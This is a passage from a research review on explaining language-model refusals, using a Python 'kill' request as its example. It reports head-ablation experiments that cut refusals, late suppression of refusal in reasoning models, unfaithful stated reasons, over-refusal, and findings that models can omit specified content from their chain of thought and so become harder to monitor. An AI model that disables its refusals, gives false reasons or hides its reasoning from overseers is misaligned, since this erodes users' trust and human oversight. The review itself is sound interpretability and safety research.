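All the checks so far can succeed on an internal score while the model keeps refusing. Frank tested this in Phi-4-mini by removing groups of heads and having two people judge the replies to harmful requests without knowing which heads were missing. They judged 198 replies, 33 for each condition, and agreed on 194. A third person settled the other four.

| Heads removed | Refusals out of 33 |
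|---|---|
| None | 33 |
| L13.H7, the leading head | 32 |
| Five heads in layer 13 | 30 |
| Seven heads in layer 16 | 30 |
| Ten heads spread across layers | 8 |
| A mixed group of 26 heads | 14 |

The model refused almost as often without L13.H7, Frank's candidate gate in this model. With so few replies, the data are compatible with a fall in the refusal rate of up to 15 percentage points, so the head may have a small effect, but most refusals can't depend on it.

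Removing the ten heads had a much larger effect. Readers judged 15 prompts both with and without those heads. On 11 of them, the model went from refusing to not refusing, and on none did it change the other way. The experiment lacked the most direct comparison, which would have been removing ten random heads. Still, the weaker result for the group of 26 suggests that the number of heads removed isn't the whole explanation. The readers labeled only whether the model refused, so some of the replies that weren't refusals may have been nonsense.

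Frank also checked whether an internal score could replace reading the replies. Across all conditions, the change in the score correlated moderately with refusal (0.43). Once Frank removed the differences between conditions, the correlation was −0.09, which is indistinguishable from zero. The score could help show that removing ten heads does more than removing one, but there was no evidence that it could predict which requests the model would answer. The −0.09 estimate is weak because nearly all replies in three of the five conditions were refusals.

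Gemma-2-2B was an even clearer example of an internal effect that didn't reach the reply. Removing its candidate gate had weakened some later heads, but when Frank intervened on a whole group of heads, refusals fell only from 30 of 30 to 29. For the Python request, the developer should therefore generate several full replies with and without the change, and read them.

### Why the methods point to different components

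Zong and colleagues' transplants pointed to feed-forward blocks, while Frank's tests and the safety-head studies pointed to attention heads. These findings can all be right, because each method makes a different comparison.

| Method | What it compares | What a strong result means |
|---|---|---|
| Weight transplantation | Two models on the same prompts | Safety training changed these weights in a way that can cause refusals |
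| Direct logit attribution | The contributions within a run | The component added directly to the score for refusing |
| Activation interchange | Two prompts in the same model | The component's response to the difference between the prompts matters |
| Knockout | The same prompt with and without a head | Later components depend on that head |
| Reading the replies | Answers before and after a change | The change ends the refusal |

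Zong and colleagues say that their experiments locate where safety-relevant information is stored but don't show how the model computes with it. Transplantation misses weights that safety training left unchanged, so it could find a feed-forward block that learned to turn "kill" into a refusal but miss an older attention head that passes the information about "kill" to that block. Interchange could find both, because their activations differ between "kill" and "stop".

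Part of the disagreement also comes from what researchers chose to test. The Ships score and Frank's main interchange test covered only heads, so a list of "refusal heads" may only reflect that choice.

Even two methods meant to answer the same question can disagree. Li and Subramani found that circuits from two fast attribution methods had an average overlap of only 0.23 for the same task, while circuits that one of those methods found for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56. The choice of method affected the list of components more than the choice of task did here. A developer who uses only one of these methods could therefore get a list that depends as much on the method as on the refusal.

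### Whether there is only one correct explanation

Better methods might not remove all of this disagreement, because a model may have several equally good explanations. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied networks small enough to check every possible circuit. In one network that had learned to output 1 when exactly one of its two inputs was 1, they found 85 circuits that each reproduced its behaviour perfectly. On average, each circuit had more than 500 possible interpretations of its neurons as logical steps. Preferring the smallest circuit still left more than one candidate.

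The number of explanations grew with network size and fell, up to a point, when a network had to learn several tasks at once. Language models are far larger but learn far more tasks, so it's hard to predict from these results how many explanations a refusal would have.

Yavuz provides more direct evidence by testing every combination of the 12 selected neurons in three language models of one to two billion parameters. Copying the activations of all 12 changed the preferred answer for 28 questions. For 17 of these, two groups with no neuron in common could each change the answer alone. Yavuz based this on the models' scores and didn't generate an answer for every group. Some of the effect was disruption, since copying activations from an unrelated question substantially lowered the right answer's score.

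Separate groups were more common when the model was less sure of its answer. They existed for 13 of the 15 questions where the right answer had a small lead and for 4 of the 13 where it had a large one. Yavuz chose the cutoff between small and large leads after seeing some of the results, so this is only suggestive. If it holds for refusals, borderline cases like the Python request would be most likely to have several explanations.

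Méloux and colleagues ask whether an explanation needs to be unique, since one that predicts and controls a model's behaviour can be useful even if it isn't. Uniqueness may not matter at all to the programmer, but it matters to a developer who wants to repair the model, because repairing one group of components could leave another that still causes the refusal.

### The least evidence for naming a component

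Before telling the programmer "this head caused your refusal", the developer should confirm that the model consistently refuses the exact prompt. Replacing the head's activation with the one from "How do I stop a Python process?" must then make the model give a real answer in most runs, while doing the same to random heads in the same layers must rarely have that effect. The model should still refuse when the replacement activation comes from another refused request. If it doesn't, the swap may only be disrupting the model. The result should also hold for several rewordings of the prompt.

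This would justify saying that the head was necessary for the refusal. To say that it was enough by itself, the developer would also need to show that inserting its activation from the "kill" run into the "stop" run makes the model refuse. If removing the head has no effect because a backup takes over, the developer can hold the backup at its original value and test again. If two active heads can each cause the refusal, an accurate attribution includes both. In each case, a high rank, a large direct attribution or a high score on the refusal direction isn't enough evidence.

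A single head will probably meet this standard for few refusals. Maskey and colleagues rarely ended a refusal by swapping one head, so the developer will usually have to name a group of heads or say nothing about components. Showing that the word "kill" made the difference is much easier, because the developer only has to resend the request with "stop" in its place.

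## Comparing the attribution with the model's stated reasons

The programmer can resend the request with "stop" in place of "kill", but can't swap activations or ablate heads. Unless the developer shares the results of such tests, the only explanation the programmer gets is the one the model writes, such as "I can't help with harming animals."

The model writes its stated reason for refusing one probable token at a time, like any other text, and its training makes some kinds of reason more probable than others. No step in this process checks the reason against the heads and feed-forward blocks that raised the score for refusing. In Arditi and colleagues' yoga example, the model cited the strain on the body, although the researchers had caused the refusal.

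A stated reason may also be correct. It is usually about the request, while an attribution is about the network, so the developer can't compare the two directly and has to work out what would follow if the reason were correct. If the model refused because it took "Python" to be an animal, replacing that word should normally end the refusal, and so should patching in activations from a run without the word.

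### The reasons models give

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, sent 200 harmful prompts to 16 models and sorted the refusals by the reason given. An ethical reason describes the request as harmful, illegal or otherwise wrong. A policy reason refers to the model's rules, and a capacity reason refers to something the model lacks, such as access to a tool. A bare refusal gives no reason. Two of the researchers labelled 100 replies by hand and agreed on every reason. GPT-5.5 matched the human label on 72 of the 77 refusals in that sample, and then labelled the full set.

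Overall, 70% of the refusals included an ethical reason, 23% included no reason, 6% cited policy and 1% cited capacity. Claude Opus 4.6 gave ethical reasons in 92% of its refusals. Three older models mostly gave no reason: GPT-4o in 92% of its refusals, Llama-3.1-8B in 77% and Llama-3.1-70B in 68%. Much of the research on refusal components uses Llama-3.1-8B, so many of the refusals that researchers have traced probably had no stated reason to compare with the attribution.

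These percentages describe the wording of refusals, not their causes. If a model writes "this could hurt someone", Li and colleagues count that as an ethical reason, whether or not a representation of harm contributed to the refusal. Policy and ethical reasons may also come from the same training, since they differ in whether the refusal is worded in terms of the model's rules or a problem with the request. All the prompts were harmful, so the mix of reasons could differ for over-refusals.

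The opening words of refusals have changed too. OpenAI and Anthropic models released in early 2024 apologised in more than 90% of their refusals, but by early 2026 the rate had fallen to between 0% and 4%. A developer whose attribution measures refusal by the logit of "Sorry" could therefore miss most refusals by a newer model, and should choose the opening words from that model's own replies.

### Predicting a refusal

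Stated reasons would deserve more trust if models had some knowledge of their own refusals. *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (Gondil, 2026) tested whether models can at least predict their refusals. Gondil assembled 300 requests on ten sensitive topics, at five levels of harm, with two paraphrases of each. In one conversation, the model predicted whether it would refuse a request and rated its confidence from 1 to 5. It received the request itself in a new conversation, with no record of the prediction.

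The table gives the percentage of correct predictions, overall and by how often the model refused the different versions of a request:

| Share of versions refused | Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5.2 | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All requests | 93.0 | 95.7 | 88.9 | 80.0 |
| 0–20% | 93.8 | 98.8 | 96.4 | 68.7 |
| 20–40% | 75.0 | 77.8 | 66.0 | 55.6 |
| 60–80% | 75.0 | 78.8 | 69.1 | 66.7 |
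| 80–100% | 100 | 96.5 | 95.8 | 98.9 |

Llama's overall accuracy was low mainly because it predicted that it would refuse requests it then answered. Gondil counted partial refusals as refusals. Counting only full refusals lowered GPT-5.2's accuracy to 56.8% but hardly changed Llama's.

The middle rows are the most informative because they cover requests where the wording decided whether the model refused. Each request had three versions, and in most of these cases the model refused one or two of them. A model that made the same prediction for all three could be right at most about 67% of the time. The Claude models did slightly better, so their predictions seem to have followed the wording to some extent. The predictions from GPT-5.2 and Llama don't show this.

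Gondil also found almost no requests that a model refused about half the time, and concludes that models' behaviour is rarely ambiguous. But with three versions of each request, the share refused would almost always be zero, one third, two thirds or one, so the experiment could not have found many such requests.

Claude Sonnet 4 did worst on requests that Gondil had labelled "likely harmful", where 20.7% of its predictions were wrong. On borderline requests, one level lower in harm, 9.0% were wrong. These two levels account for about 58 of its 63 errors. Gondil reports an actual refusal rate of 57% for likely harmful requests and 0.3% for borderline ones. Always predicting that the model would answer borderline requests would therefore have been more accurate than the model's own predictions.

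A model can also predict its refusals correctly without knowing what causes them. Someone who had read many refusals could predict that a chatbot won't explain how to build a bomb, without knowing anything about its activations. A model could do the same by judging how harmful a request looks. Sonnet 4's errors fit this explanation, since in 60 of the 63 it predicted a refusal and then answered. Gondil did not test whether a different model could predict Sonnet 4's refusals just as well. That test would have helped separate self-knowledge from general knowledge about refusals.

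For the Python request, the model could correctly predict that it would refuse but give the snake as its reason when only the verb caused the refusal. It could also wrongly predict that it would answer. This could happen if it based the prediction on harm and represented the request as harmless but refused anyway, as Zhao and colleagues found for other over-refusals.

### When the model reasons before refusing

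Reasoning models write a chain of thought before they answer, so a reason given there could have helped cause the refusal, unlike one that the model writes only after it has begun to refuse.

Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, tested whether the chain of thought affects the outcome in four open models. For each of 1,946 prompts, harmful or borderline, they generated five separate chains of thought, then five answers from each one. An automatic grader scored every answer from 0 for a refusal to 1 for full compliance. They then compared two standard deviations:

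$$\sigma_{\text{all}} = \sigma[s_i], \qquad \sigma_{\text{fixed}} = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{j=1}^{5}\sigma[s_{ij}]$$

Here $s_i$ contains all 25 scores for prompt $i$, and $s_{ij}$ contains the five scores that followed chain of thought $j$. Suppose that for the Python request, three chains always led to a refusal and two always led to an answer. The 25 scores would be 15 zeros and 10 ones, so $\sigma_{\text{all}}$ would be 0.49 and $\sigma_{\text{fixed}}$ would be zero. If instead every chain led to three refusals and two answers, $\sigma_{\text{all}}$ and $\sigma_{\text{fixed}}$ would both be 0.49, and which chain the model had written would make no difference.

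Fixing the chain of thought reduced the variation in all four models, to an average standard deviation of only 0.003 in GPT-OSS-20B. Because all five chains followed the same prompt, the differences between their outcomes must come from the words the model happened to generate while reasoning. This is good evidence that the written reasoning affects refusals, at least on prompts where the outcome varies. When a model refuses all 25 times, the test can't show whether the refusal was determined before the reasoning began or all five chains led to it.

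The reasons in the text may still not determine the outcome. Yamaguchi and colleagues tested when the outcome was settled, using 32 prompts per model for which the chain of thought made a large difference. They cut each chain after its first sentence, then after its second, and so on, and let the model finish ten times from each cut. In GPT-OSS-20B, the outcome became fixed gradually. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a smaller model trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1, the first sentence often settled it.

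For one prompt, two opening sentences with nearly the same meaning led to average scores of 0.00 and 0.98, and to 0.13 and 1.00 in another model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output. The small difference in wording affected the scores far more than anything a reader would recognise as a reason. Such a chain of thought could contain several sentences of argument for a decision that the opening had already largely determined.

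Attributing a refusal to parts of the network is also harder when the model reasons before answering. Yamaguchi and colleagues computed refusal directions for the four models and found that removing them changed the outcome less reliably than in models that don't reason. Removing them also typically cut scores on ordinary reasoning tests by 5% to 30%. The Python prompt's score on a single direction would therefore probably explain less of a reasoning model's refusal.

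### A refusal signal that drops before the answer

A model's written reasoning can also conflict with its answer. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* tracks a probe's estimate of the chance of refusal, token by token, while a model reasons about a harmful request. In models with poor safety records, the estimate rose, levelled off at about the level found in safer models, and then fell sharply over the last few tokens, which are the fixed markers that close the reasoning. Models with better safety records showed little or no drop.

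The researchers think the weaker models detect the harm and are on course to refuse, but certain attention heads suppress the refusal at the last moment. When the researchers cut the reasoning short, the drop was smaller and the models refused more often.

The evidence for an intention to refuse is weaker than the evidence for the drop. The researchers trained the probe on only 256 examples. The refusal examples were harmful requests and the rest were ordinary conversations, so the probe may detect harmful subject matter rather than an intention to refuse. In that case, the high level would show only that the model was processing something dangerous. They also trained the probe on activations from the final token position, so its estimates in the middle of the reasoning are less certain.

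Even if the drop comes late, the first sentence could still determine the outcome, because the heads active at the closing markers read from the earlier text and it could affect what they do. Either way, a user could read a chain of thought in which the model calls a request harmful and then get an answer to it. The programmer would more likely see the reverse, where the model identifies the Python request as a software question in its reasoning but refuses anyway. The experiments on the drop concern harmful requests, so they don't show how often that happens.

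### Changing what the reason cites

To test a stated reason without looking inside the model, developers can change whatever the reason cites, ask again, and see whether the decision changes. *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?* (Rastogi, 2026) develops this test in detail for multiple-choice questions, where the candidates are possible answers such as films or people.

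In one example, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was asked which film's director died later. The model read a short profile of each of six films, chose one, and said it had ruled out *The Hole in the Wall* because the profile didn't mention the director's death. Rastogi added a sentence about the director's death to that profile and asked again, and the model switched to *The Hole in the Wall*. When Rastogi instead added an unrelated sentence of similar length, the model kept its original choice. It also kept that choice when Rastogi added either sentence to the profile of a film the model hadn't mentioned.

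Here the stated reason passed the test, but the overall results are less clear. On 25 questions in the main run, which used three models, the model switched to the edited option only when given the relevant sentence. On 7, it switched only when given the irrelevant one. The ratio of 3.57 is unlikely to be due to chance (95% confidence interval 1.54 to 8.26), but the net difference is 18 questions out of about 380, or roughly five percentage points. On most questions, supplying the fact that the model had called missing made no more difference than supplying an irrelevant one.

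The effect did not clearly recur in a second set of three models, where the counts were 10 and 6, but these counts are too small to rule it out. In a version with six options, an irrelevant sentence changed the choice more often when Rastogi placed it in the profile of the option the model had named than in the profile of one it hadn't. The rejected option may be the model's second choice, which almost any disturbance could push into first place. The relevant and irrelevant sentences also differed in fluency, and the main effect was weaker among the pairs closest in fluency. Rastogi concludes that it is still unknown whether the stated reasons caused the original decisions.

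In about 32% of the specific rejections, the model's output described a fact as missing when the profile contained it. A developer should check whether a stated reason is true of the text before testing whether it had any effect, because the first check is simpler.

### Applying the test to a refusal

Suppose the model refuses the Python request and says that it can't help with harming animals. The developer could try three edits:

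| Edited request | What changes |
|---|---|
| "How do I kill a Java process?" | Removes the word that could mean an animal, but keeps the verb |
| "How do I kill a Python process today?" | Changes nothing that the reason cites |
| "How do I stop a Python process?" | Removes the violent verb, but keeps the word that could mean an animal |

If the model answers the first edited prompt but still refuses the second, the result supports the stated reason. If it answers both, almost any change may be enough to end this refusal. The third edit is the easiest way to get an answer, but it tests the reason poorly. Stopping an animal doesn't harm it, so an answer would fit both the stated reason and a simple reaction to the word "kill".

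If the model refuses the Java request too, it didn't need to misread the original prompt as being about a snake in order to refuse. The misreading may still have contributed, because the verb and the misreading could each have been enough, as with two heads that can each cause a refusal. To find out, the developer would need the internal tests, such as checking whether a feature for snakes was active on the original prompt and whether adding it to a run where the model would otherwise answer causes a refusal.

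Rastogi's design fits best when the model's stated reason is that the request lacks information. If the stated reason were that the request might not be about software, the developer could add "The process is a program on my computer" and compare the effect with that of adding an unrelated sentence of the same length. Ethical reasons are often too general to test this way, because "this could cause harm" doesn't identify anything to edit. Editing the request can't test a policy reason either, though removing the operator's instruction from the system prompt might. If the refusal includes no reason, there is no explanation to test.

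The developer also has to decide reliably whether each reply is a refusal. Rastogi's first rule for reading the model's choice picked the option the model had just rejected in 17.1% of the replies where it was possible to check. Without a correction to the rule, six comparisons would have appeared significant instead of four. A rule that counts any reply containing "I can't" as a refusal could make a similar mistake, because models sometimes announce a refusal and then do what the user asked.

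The test also works in the other direction. Rastogi describes an earlier method by Atanasova and colleagues, who inserted text that changed a model's decision and then checked whether its explanation reflected the insertion. A developer could add an alarming but irrelevant word to a request the model normally answers. If the model then refuses and gives a reason unrelated to that word, the stated reason leaves out a cause of the refusal.

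### Training models to describe their own computations

Developers could also train models to give more accurate reasons. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) used the results of experiments on a model as training examples. In one task, they ran Qwen3-8B on the beginning of a factual sentence, such as "Paris is the capital of", and patched in activations from a similar one, such as "Rome is the capital of". They then trained a copy of Qwen3-8B to predict whether the patch would change the next word, and to what.

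The second task is closer to a question that a user might ask. They added a hint, such as "Hint: B", to multiple-choice questions and trained the copy to predict how the original model's answer would change without it. The table shows how often each model predicted the whole result correctly:

| Model making the prediction | Patching an activation | Removing the hint |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 64.0% | 83.4% |
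| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 54.1% | 58.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 5.0% | 8.9% |

The researchers chose the questions so that removing the hint would change Qwen3-8B's answer in about half the cases. Without special training, the model predicted a change only 8.6% of the time. It was therefore a very poor source of information about what had influenced its answers, though training improved its predictions greatly.

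Li and colleagues included Llama to test whether a model explains itself better than another model can. It does, by about 10 percentage points in the first task and 25 in the second. But Llama scored 54.1% in the first task, so most of the skill there didn't depend on being the same model. The advantage may also come from having similar activations. In a third task, describing features inside Llama-3.1-8B, the earlier Llama-3-8B did about as well as Llama-3.1-8B itself, while the much larger Llama-3.1-70B did worse.

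None of the tasks involved refusals. To extend the method to them, the developer would need to remove words from many refused requests, record which removals led to an answer, and train a copy of the model on the results. The copy could then predict for the programmer whether the model would have answered without the word "kill". For a single word, though, deleting it and resending the request would be simpler and more reliable. The method would be more useful for questions that require patching, which take more work to answer directly, but the trained copy was wrong on more than a third of those questions.

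The explanation would also come from the trained copy, not the model that refused. Li and colleagues recommend checking such explanations against direct experiments when the stakes are high, and they warn that better self-descriptions could lead users to trust a model too much.

### Decisions without visible reasoning

Developers who want to know why a reasoning model refused often start with its chain of thought, but that text may become less informative. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models before their release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that let people oversee these models are weakening. According to the technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), some are weakening faster than AISI expected.

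One of these changes is that models can solve harder problems without writing out any steps. According to a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, working without written steps, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for the earlier models tested was about six minutes.

Recent models are also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, although they still struggle to do so over tens of thousands of words. 凤凰网科技 notes that these tests used explicit instructions and the institute gave no figures for how often models leave content out in ordinary use.

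OpenAI's researchers expect the trend to continue. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) found that models reason better without a written chain of thought when pre-training has made them better at predicting text. Some changes to a model's design also improve this ability. Reinforcement learning can increase a model's control over what its reasoning contains, as can training on text written by other models. The researchers describe both abilities as imperfect proxies for how well people can monitor a model.

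These results don't measure how often a model decides to refuse without writing down why. But deciding whether the Python request is dangerous should take far less work than solving a 40-minute mathematics problem, and models that write no reasoning already make such decisions. A chain of thought that never mentions snakes is therefore weak evidence that the misreading played no part. The developer should test the reasons in a chain of thought with the same edits used to test reasons in the answer.

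## What explanations of refusals do for users

An explanation of a refusal may make a user less annoyed, lead them to trust the chatbot more, help them predict what else it will refuse, or show them what caused the refusal. It can do any one of these without the others. Suppose a programmer asks how to kill a Python process and the chatbot replies, "I can't help with harming animals." This may annoy the programmer less than "Sorry" alone. But if the word "kill" caused the refusal, the programmer could be satisfied with the explanation and still wrongly predict that the chatbot will answer "How do I kill a Java process?"

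Researchers measure satisfaction with rating scales or by letting people choose between two replies. They measure trust by asking whether a system seems reliable or by observing whether people act on its answers. To measure prediction, they ask people what the system will do with a new request, then check what it does. Whether people know the real reason for a refusal is the hardest to measure, because researchers have to establish that reason before they can mark anyone's answer.

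*Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (2025) describes earlier user studies in which counterfactual explanations, which tell people what change would have led to a different decision, improved some outcomes but not others. In one study, the explanations raised satisfaction and trust but did not significantly improve people's predictions of the system's decisions compared with simpler approaches. In another, by Wang and Yin, people predicted the decisions better but did not reliably feel more confident. Research on refusals has mostly measured satisfaction.

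### Bare refusals and explained ones

*As an AI language model, I cannot* (Wester, Schrills and colleagues, 2024) compared four styles of refusal in two studies, one about tasks beyond a model's abilities and one about requests that its policies restrict. The sample was small, about 105 people according to *RAW* (Kireyev, 2026). Participants found a brief refusal with no reason more frustrating and less useful, appropriate and relevant than the other styles. They generally liked the diverting style, which steers the user towards something else. That style offers help as well as a softer refusal, so its popularity is weak evidence that people value reasons.

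Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, tested explanations more directly with 480 people in the United States. Each participant dealt with four chatbots and put two requests to each, imagining a harmless motive for one and a harmful motive for the other. The chatbot answered one request fully and responded to the other in one of four ways. It refused directly, refused with a reason, refused but offered related information, or gave a deliberately vague answer without mentioning that it was holding anything back. Zheng and colleagues call the vague answer partial compliance. The table gives the average ratings, on scales from 1 to 7, that follow from their regression results:

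| Response | Satisfaction | Transparency | Frustration | Would use again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 5.52 | 5.35 | 2.30 | 5.49 |
| Direct refusal | 2.07 | 2.72 | 5.15 | 2.51 |
| Refusal with a reason | 2.84 | 4.25 | 4.61 | 3.30 |
| Refusal with an alternative | 2.78 | 3.58 | 4.57 | 3.24 |
| Partial compliance | 4.11 | 4.41 | 3.41 | 4.28 |

Adding a reason to a refusal raised satisfaction by 0.77 points, but participants were still much less satisfied than with a full answer. The gain was about the same whether they imagined a harmless or harmful motive, so reasons seem to help with over-refusals as much as with justified refusals.

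The largest gain was in transparency, which rose by 1.53 points. People rated only how transparent the chatbot's decision about what to disclose seemed, so the gain doesn't show that they understood the refusal better. Partial compliance scored slightly higher than an explained refusal, even though it conceals that the chatbot is withholding something. Users can therefore give a high transparency rating without knowing that the chatbot has refused.

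### What users choose and what they do next

People in an experiment may rate a refusal differently from people who wanted the answer. In *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, Pasch (2025) used 49,938 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where people enter a request, see replies from two models and vote for the better one. Pasch trained a classifier to separate ethical refusals, made on moral, legal or safety grounds, from technical refusals, made because the model lacks an ability or information. Ordinary answers won 36% of their comparisons, technical refusals 16% and ethical refusals 8%. When the other model gave an ordinary answer, ethical refusals won only 4%.

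Pasch found that an ethical refusal lowered a reply's chance of winning by about 37 percentage points and a technical refusal by 21, after controlling for the models, the length of the replies and other factors. Pasch suggests that ethical refusals can seem patronising. But the two kinds of refusal also follow different requests, and someone who asks for a crude joke may want an answer more than someone who asks a chatbot for today's gold price. OpenAI's moderation tool did not flag about 70% of the requests that led to ethical refusals. Ethical refusals of these unflagged requests won 7% of the time, compared with 11% for flagged requests.

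Longer ethical refusals did better with voters. Each standard deviation of extra length was associated with a gain of 9 percentage points, and Pasch recommends that refusals give context, reasons or alternatives. But the same increase in length was associated with a gain of 7.9 points across all replies, including ordinary answers, so voters may have favored longer refusals because they like longer replies in general, whether or not the refusals gave a reason.

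Kireyev used public chat logs to compare how often users sent another message after a model refused a request and after the same model answered a nearly identical one. Such differences in response occur partly because a model's output is partly random. In seven of the 13 combinations of model and chat log with enough data, users were clearly less likely to send another message after a refusal, by 3 to 17 percentage points. The other six showed no clear effect.

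With the November 2023 version of GPT-4 Turbo, short refusals led to a drop of 16.6 points and long ones to a drop of 9.6. This fits the idea that giving reasons softens a refusal, but Kireyev did not separate refusals that gave reasons from those that were merely long. Sending another message is also a poor sign of satisfaction, because a frustrated programmer who repeats the Python question would count as a user the chatbot had kept. In one log of conversations with GPT-3.5 Turbo, 78% of the non-empty messages after a refusal repeated or escalated the refused request.

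### Rare and frequent refusals

*When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested whether explanations still help when refusals become common. The researchers divided 599 people in the United States into five groups, and each person read 18 questions with replies prepared in advance. One group saw nine true answers and nine false ones. Two groups saw two refusals and two saw four, with the remaining replies split equally between true and false answers. One group in each pair also saw a reason for each refusal.

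The questions covered subjects such as health, law and finance. An unexplained refusal consisted of a sentence such as "I'm unable to answer that question." The explained version added that the system had found too little relevant information, or that the information it had found was conflicting. Participants rated their satisfaction with every reply from 1 to 5:

| Refusals among the 18 replies | Satisfaction without a reason | Satisfaction with a reason | Difference |
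|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.23 | 1.91 | 0.68 |
| 4 | 1.24 | 1.41 | 0.18, not statistically significant |

The effect of explanations differed between the two frequencies in a direct test (p = 0.001). Nahar and colleagues conclude that explanations can make an occasional refusal more acceptable but can't make up for refusing too often. However, participants saw each reason once with two refusals and twice, in the same words, with four, so they may have tired of the repeated sentence rather than of the refusals. Refusals without a reason scored about the same at both frequencies, but those scores were already near the minimum and had little room to fall.

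It made no difference which of the two reasons participants saw. Even the group that saw two explained refusals was slightly less satisfied on average over all 18 replies (3.21) than the group that saw no refusals (3.38).

### Preferring false answers

In every group that saw refusals, participants were most satisfied with true answers, then with false ones, and least satisfied with refusals. Answers of either kind scored about 1.9 points higher than refusals on average. Participants rated false answers about 0.8 points lower than true ones for accuracy on a five-point scale.

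This doesn't show that people prefer an answer they know to be false, since a gap of 0.8 points is consistent with many participants having believed many of the false answers. They also had not chosen the questions and did not have to act on the replies, so a false answer did them no harm. The programmer would soon discover that an invented command doesn't stop the process, and might then wish the chatbot had refused. Still, Nahar and colleagues point out that training a model on preferences like these would reward it for guessing.

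Nahar and colleagues found that participants' dislike of refusing systems varied with their need for cognitive closure, meaning how strongly they want definite answers. Participants with a high need for closure rated the system that never refused 0.41 points above the average for the refusing systems. They also saw less difference in accuracy between true and false answers, so the users most inclined to favour a system that always answers may also be the most likely to accept its mistakes. Need for closure did not affect how much explanations improved satisfaction with refusals.

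### Trust in the other answers

Nahar and colleagues found no sign that occasional refusals make a system seem more careful and the answers it does give more believable. Perceived accuracy was about the same in all five groups, and participants did not think the refusing systems were more confident in their answers.

At the end, participants also rated the whole system on 13 items. Three were about trust (whether the system was trustworthy, believable and reliable), and the rest covered qualities such as friendliness and usefulness. Neither refusals nor explanations had a clear overall effect on the average across the 13 items. Nahar and colleagues did not analyse the trust items separately, so the experiment provides only indirect evidence about trust.

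Higher trust would not have been a good result here either, because half of the answers the system gave were false. An explanation is more useful if it helps users trust the system's correct answers and doubt its false ones. To test for this, researchers would have to measure people's trust in each answer and check whether it was higher for the correct ones.

The experiment is even weaker evidence about safety refusals. People can look elsewhere if they learn that a chatbot found conflicting information, but they may feel accused if they learn that their request seemed dangerous. Participants also couldn't reply or rephrase, unlike users in an ordinary conversation. *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026), which concerns mental health support, treats refusals as experiences that develop over a conversation, which the experiments by Zheng, Nahar and their colleagues could not capture.

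### Predicting the next refusal

No published experiment appears to have shown people a safety refusal with an explanation and then tested whether they could predict the next refusal. In Gondil's experiment, models rather than people predicted refusals. Nahar and colleagues rotated the refusals so that every question was equally likely to receive one, which left participants no pattern to learn.

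The closest test with people used ordinary questions rather than refusals. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) showed participants a model's answer to a yes-or-no question, such as whether a cheetah could outrun a car. Participants then predicted the model's answer to a related question, such as whether a cheetah could outrun a sports car. The human test used 50 starting questions, each with seven related questions. Participants predicted more accurately when they could also read the model's explanation of its first answer.

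Hong and Roth ran a larger version with two language models making the predictions. Explanations raised the weaker model's accuracy by about 30 percentage points on average and the stronger model's by about 15, since the stronger one already predicted well without them. Explanations the answering model wrote after its answer helped about as much as reasoning it wrote first, so an explanation can improve predictions even if it played no part in producing the answer.

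The result may not carry over to refusals. An explanation of the cheetah answer probably includes the model's speed estimates, which also bear on the question about the sports car. "This could cause harm" fits almost any safety refusal and gives the programmer no way to tell whether "terminate" would be safer than "kill". A more specific reason might help, but more detail does not guarantee better predictions. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents three tools for reading a model's activations, but the agents became no better at predicting how changes to a prompt would affect the model's behaviour.

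Social media offers a looser comparison. *Who Should Set the Standards?* (2025) describes an earlier study in which explanations of why a platform had removed a post guided users' later behaviour, whether a person or a bot had written them. But users could change their behaviour without learning to predict the moderators. Similarly, a programmer who had received a warning about violence might stop asking about processes altogether. The programmer would then get fewer refusals, but would also miss answers that the chatbot would have given.

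### Knowing the correct reason

Users who aren't told why a request was refused make up their own explanations. *User Negotiations of Authenticity, Ownership, and Governance on AI-Generated Video Platforms* (2025) examines comments by users of Sora, OpenAI's video generator. Users complained that it blocked harmless requests without saying why, and that it allowed something one day and blocked it the next. Many came to believe that it filtered by keyword. They may have been right, but people who see only which requests get through can't easily tell a keyword filter from a classifier or model that reacts strongly to certain words.

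An explanation could correct such theories or replace them with equally wrong ones. The experiments on explained refusals can't show which, because the reasons they used did not describe real decisions. Nahar and colleagues assigned the reasons themselves and warn against reading them as reports of a model's internal state. Zheng and colleagues instructed GPT-4o to write a refusal and a reason for every request, including harmless-looking ones it might otherwise have answered, such as "How do vaccines work?"

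Both experiments nevertheless found that giving a reason for a refusal could raise users' satisfaction. A company that chose its explanations by user ratings could therefore choose a false one that users like, and it would not be able to tell from the ratings that the explanation was false.

A better experiment would start from a refusal whose cause the developer had already tested. Suppose rewording the request had shown that the word "kill" triggered the Python refusal and that the possible reference to a snake had no effect. Researchers could show one group only the refusal, a second group the refusal with the false reason about harming animals, and a third group the refusal with the tested reason. They would then ask everyone what caused the refusal and which of several new requests the model would refuse.

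The new requests should include some for which the two reasons lead to different predictions, such as the one about the Java process. They should also include many that the model answers, since otherwise a participant who always predicted a refusal would appear to understand the model well. Researchers would need to score the two questions separately, because a participant could correctly name "kill" as the cause and still not know whether the model would also refuse "terminate".

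## Showing users what happens inside the model

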